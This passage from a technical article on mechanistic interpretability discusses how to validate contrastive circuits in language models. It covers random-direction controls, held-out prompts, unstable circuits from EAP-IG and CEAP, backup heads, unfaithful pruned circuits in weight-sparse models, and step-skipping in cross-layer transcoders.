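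The directions also need a control. We suggest drawing two random directions with the same cosine as *u* and *v*, scaling them so that their contrast score varies as much as *D* does, and fitting a circuit of the same size. If that circuit is just as faithful, the method can find a small circuit for almost any pair of directions, so finding one for French and Spanish is not a meaningful result. We know of no study that has tried this control on internal directions.

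A circuit should be tested on prompts that weren't used to find it. Bayat Makou and colleagues used 1,050 examples to find each circuit and 225 others to test it, and chose the pruning threshold on a separate set. With matched prompts, both members of a pair should go into the same set. Otherwise, the test may include a French sentence whose Spanish translation was used to find the circuit. New templates are a harder test than new sentences from an old template.

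Finally, we can steer the full model by changing the outputs of the circuit's parts and compare the result with a prediction made beforehand. In the example, doubling the output of part A should raise *D* from 1 to 3 and the common level from 9.5 to 10.5. Doubling the output of the shared part should leave *D* unchanged. Matching these predictions is harder than producing a general shift towards French. Successful steering doesn't establish that a circuit is the right one, because in the toxicity experiment described earlier, two circuits that shared only 7% of their edges both gave steering vectors that reduced toxic text.

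### Different circuits, same mechanism

Repeating the search often gives a different circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted tokens into four bands by how common they were in the training data, then searched for circuits three times per band, with new tokens each time. In their largest model, Pythia-1.4b, 21% to 27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three circuits.

Yet the circuits were almost interchangeable. When the researchers tested a circuit on another sample from the same band, it kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy. Adding one band's unique edges to the edges common to all conditions improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band itself. The same calculation gave about −6% in the two-route models from earlier, where the routes use different parts, so the test can detect a real difference.

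The likely reason is redundancy. ACDC kept only one of the two sufficient heads in the toy transformer described earlier, and it can do the same with any set of equivalent paths. A tiny change in the data can affect which path it keeps, so two circuits can have different edges and still carry out the same computation.

This evidence is limited to models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the main task is simple copying. A replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results but omitted several of the tests. Circuits did 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points better on their own band. That advantage disappeared when the researchers used zeros as ablation values, but zeros also reduced the larger models to near-chance performance, which left little to compare.

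Researchers should search for a contrastive circuit several times and keep the edges that most searches find. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Researchers should also test each circuit on the other's prompts before claiming that two contrasts have different mechanisms.

Part of the instability comes from how the search scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies an average gradient by an edge's total change in activation. Wu and colleagues point out that this gives inaccurate scores when the activation changes unevenly as the input moves from one prompt to the other. Suppose the activation rises by 1 while the gradient is 2, then by 3 while the gradient is 0. The true effect is 1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 2, but the average gradient is 1 and the total change is 4, so EAP-IG gives 1 × 4 = 4.

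Wu and colleagues' alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step, which gives 2. When they repeated the search on four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. But CEAP's circuits weren't consistently more faithful, so a more stable circuit isn't necessarily a more faithful one.

### When a circuit doesn't transfer

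Changing the sentence template can alter the circuit more than choosing new words for the same template. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found that the templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They argue that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can phrase a task in countless ways.

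Low overlap alone can't establish that, because Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits transferred well despite it. But Wu and colleagues also report a case where transfer failed. They found a circuit for each of two prompts, then swapped the circuits. The score is the probability of verb forms that fit the prompt minus the probability of forms that don't.

| | "The senators like to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parent" |
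|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The second prompt's circuit worked fairly well on the first prompt. When the first prompt's circuit was applied to the second prompt, the sign changed and the model favoured the wrong verb forms. The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges, with an overlap of 13%.

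The paper's labels for this case are confusing. The caption names the Mary and John task, but the prompts and surrounding text are about subject–verb agreement. The text also describes the intended effect as a push towards plural verbs, but the second prompt needs a singular verb, as in "The teachers the parent *likes*".

Wu and colleagues interpret the −0.224 as a push in the wrong direction, but it shows only that the borrowed circuit failed to transfer. In their test, everything outside the circuit takes its value from the contrast prompt, "The teachers the parents", which requires a plural verb. The score is therefore probably negative even with everything ablated, but Wu and colleagues don't report that baseline. If it is about −0.224, the circuit had no effect, whereas a baseline of −0.1 would mean the circuit did push the wrong way.

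### Causes that ablation misses

Ablating parts one at a time can miss causes. Mueller illustrates this with Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would break the bottle, so it still breaks if one is taken away, and by this test neither rock was a cause.

The two heads in the toy transformer are the same kind of case, since removing either one leaves the output on.

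A variant involves a backup head, which does little until another head fails. In Mueller's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Ablating the backup head has no effect, so a search will miss it. Ablating the main head has less effect than it should, because the backup takes over.

Backups can be especially misleading when we measure a difference. Suppose a head adds 2 to both scores, so it contributes nothing to *D*, but the model has a backup only for the score on *u*. After we ablate the head, the backup restores the score on *u*, while the score on *v* stays 2 points lower. *D* rises by 2, and the head looks as if it had been lowering the score on *u*. Reporting both scores would reveal the problem, since only the score on *v* has changed.

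Researchers have found backup heads in real language models. It is less certain whether these models also contain two parts that are each sufficient *at the same time*. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model, where the effects of several causes usually add up, so each cause still makes a measurable difference.

Mueller suggests several remedies. One is to switch parts on as well as off. If both heads in the toy transformer are off on the contrast prompt, switching on either one turns on the output, so this test finds both heads. More varied prompts also help, because some of them may activate only one of the heads. One can also find backups by ablating the parts already in the circuit and searching again. Testing every combination of parts would solve the problem completely, but there are far too many combinations.

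Mueller's example of the hiker and the boulder showed that effects don't always pass along a chain. Suppose a word raises a latent from 3 to 4, and *D* equals the latent's activation, capped at 3. The word affects the latent, and the latent affects *D*, since switching the latent off would lower *D* to 0. But removing the word leaves *D* at 3.

Effects do pass along the chain if the middle step lies on every path from the first to the last and if the first step can produce every value of the middle one. A single latent will rarely meet these conditions, because it has many inputs and information can flow around it. The whole residual stream is a better candidate, but it is too large to interpret. So an edge in a circuit is evidence only about the two parts it connects. To show that the word "Paris" puts French ahead of Spanish through three latents, we would have to change the word and measure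 *D*, then block the latents and check that the effect disappears.

### Readable circuits in weight-sparse models

The circuits that Gao and colleagues pruned from weight-sparse transformers are small enough to read in full, but a readable circuit can still misrepresent how the model works. A researcher who replicated the work with models trained on simple stories found several circuits that did.

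The most striking example is a nonsense task. The prompts were phrases such as "when Rita" followed by an action, and the pruning had to find a circuit that predicts "when" after female names and "is" after male names. The model had no reason to learn this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few for a behaviour the model was never trained to produce.

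Some circuits for sensible tasks also worked differently from the full model. In the circuit for "she" and "he", an attention head spread its attention evenly over all the words, whereas in the full model it attended strongly to the name. Even attention was enough in the circuit because it kept only nodes that were active on names, so the other words contributed almost nothing. In another circuit, a node that was positive for male names in the full model became negative for female names after pruning.

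Other circuits failed on new kinds of prompt. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss. When both names had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer, while the full model gave it 81%. A held-out set with the same mix of names as the pruning prompts would not have revealed this failure.

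One cause may be the objective, which rewards circuits for doing the task well rather than for matching the model. Another is normalisation. Removing most nodes makes the activations smaller, so the final normalisation scales up whatever remains, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. Holding the normalisation at its original values led to much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model but worse in another.

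These results count against this way of pruning, but not against weight-sparse training itself. The replication also replaced ablated values with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used averages. The researcher acknowledged that averages might have given more faithful circuits, with around 100 nodes for the simplest task.

We can make the ablation test harder by ablating many random subsets of what lies outside the circuit, rather than all of it at once. Suppose one part outside the circuit adds 3 to *D* and another subtracts 3. Ablating both leaves *D* unchanged, so the circuit passes, but ablating only one changes *D* by 3. A stricter test searches for the subset whose ablation changes *D* the most, but the search needs limits, or even good circuits will fail because of noise. If the two parts always cancel because the same word activates both, leaving them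 out may still be right, but the test at least shows that the circuit depends on this cancellation.

Sparse weights don't solve the problem of templates either. Wu and colleagues tested Gao and colleagues' models on closing a string with the right quotation mark. Circuits for different templates overlapped by 0.31 on average in a sparse model and by 0.37 in a dense model with a similar loss. In sparser models, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the extra overlap may come from parts that do several unrelated jobs.

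### Shortcuts in transcoder graphs

Attribution graphs face a related problem, because they trace a score through a substitute for the model's MLP layers. The substitute can give the right output by a different route. Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research articles from Anthropic, demonstrates this with a model that computes absolute values. Two neurons are enough for each number *x*:

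|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

Even for a computation this simple, a transcoder can learn a different method from the model's. Suppose the input (3, −2) is very common. A transcoder could use one latent for 3 and another for −2, or a single latent that recognises the whole input and writes (3, 2). Using a single latent is sparser, so training may favour it, even though it memorises an answer that the model computes.

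Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in a model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests them on a small model that evaluates logical expressions, where the correct circuit is known. The model reaches its answer in several steps, but because the transcoder's latents write directly to later layers, it can replace those steps with a sum of one-step circuits that give the same output. Penalties for using too many latents can encourage this, since skipping a step uses fewer latents. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes produce very different circuits for the same behaviour, which means that at least one of the circuits is wrong but doesn't show which one.

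Other researchers have been more favourable to cross-layer transcoders. David, who led a replication of Marks and colleagues' method in GPT-2 small, looked at the most important SAE latent for each of five prompts. Only two of the five matched the model's top prediction, and the latents that fed into those two explained little. He and his collaborators concluded that circuits need latents that span layers, partly because Anthropic's cross-layer graphs had revealed a complete procedure for adding two-digit numbers. But five prompts is a small sample, and their argument depends on how well the graphs explain the behaviour to a reader. A graph that skips steps might explain it just as well.

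Testing the graph on unfamiliar inputs would catch a latent that has only memorised common ones. But Lange, in a discussion of the work on skipped steps, points out that this can't prove the graph is faithful. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, so we have to look at their intermediate steps to tell them apart.

A contrastive circuit has to be tested in the original model, because both scores in *u* − *v* still pass through the same substitute model. Suppose we ask for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph for "Austin" minus "Sacramento" runs straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". We can replace the original model's representation of Texas with its representation of California and leave the word "Dallas" as it is. If the answer changes to "Sacramento", the original model uses the state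 as an intermediate step, which the graph has left out.
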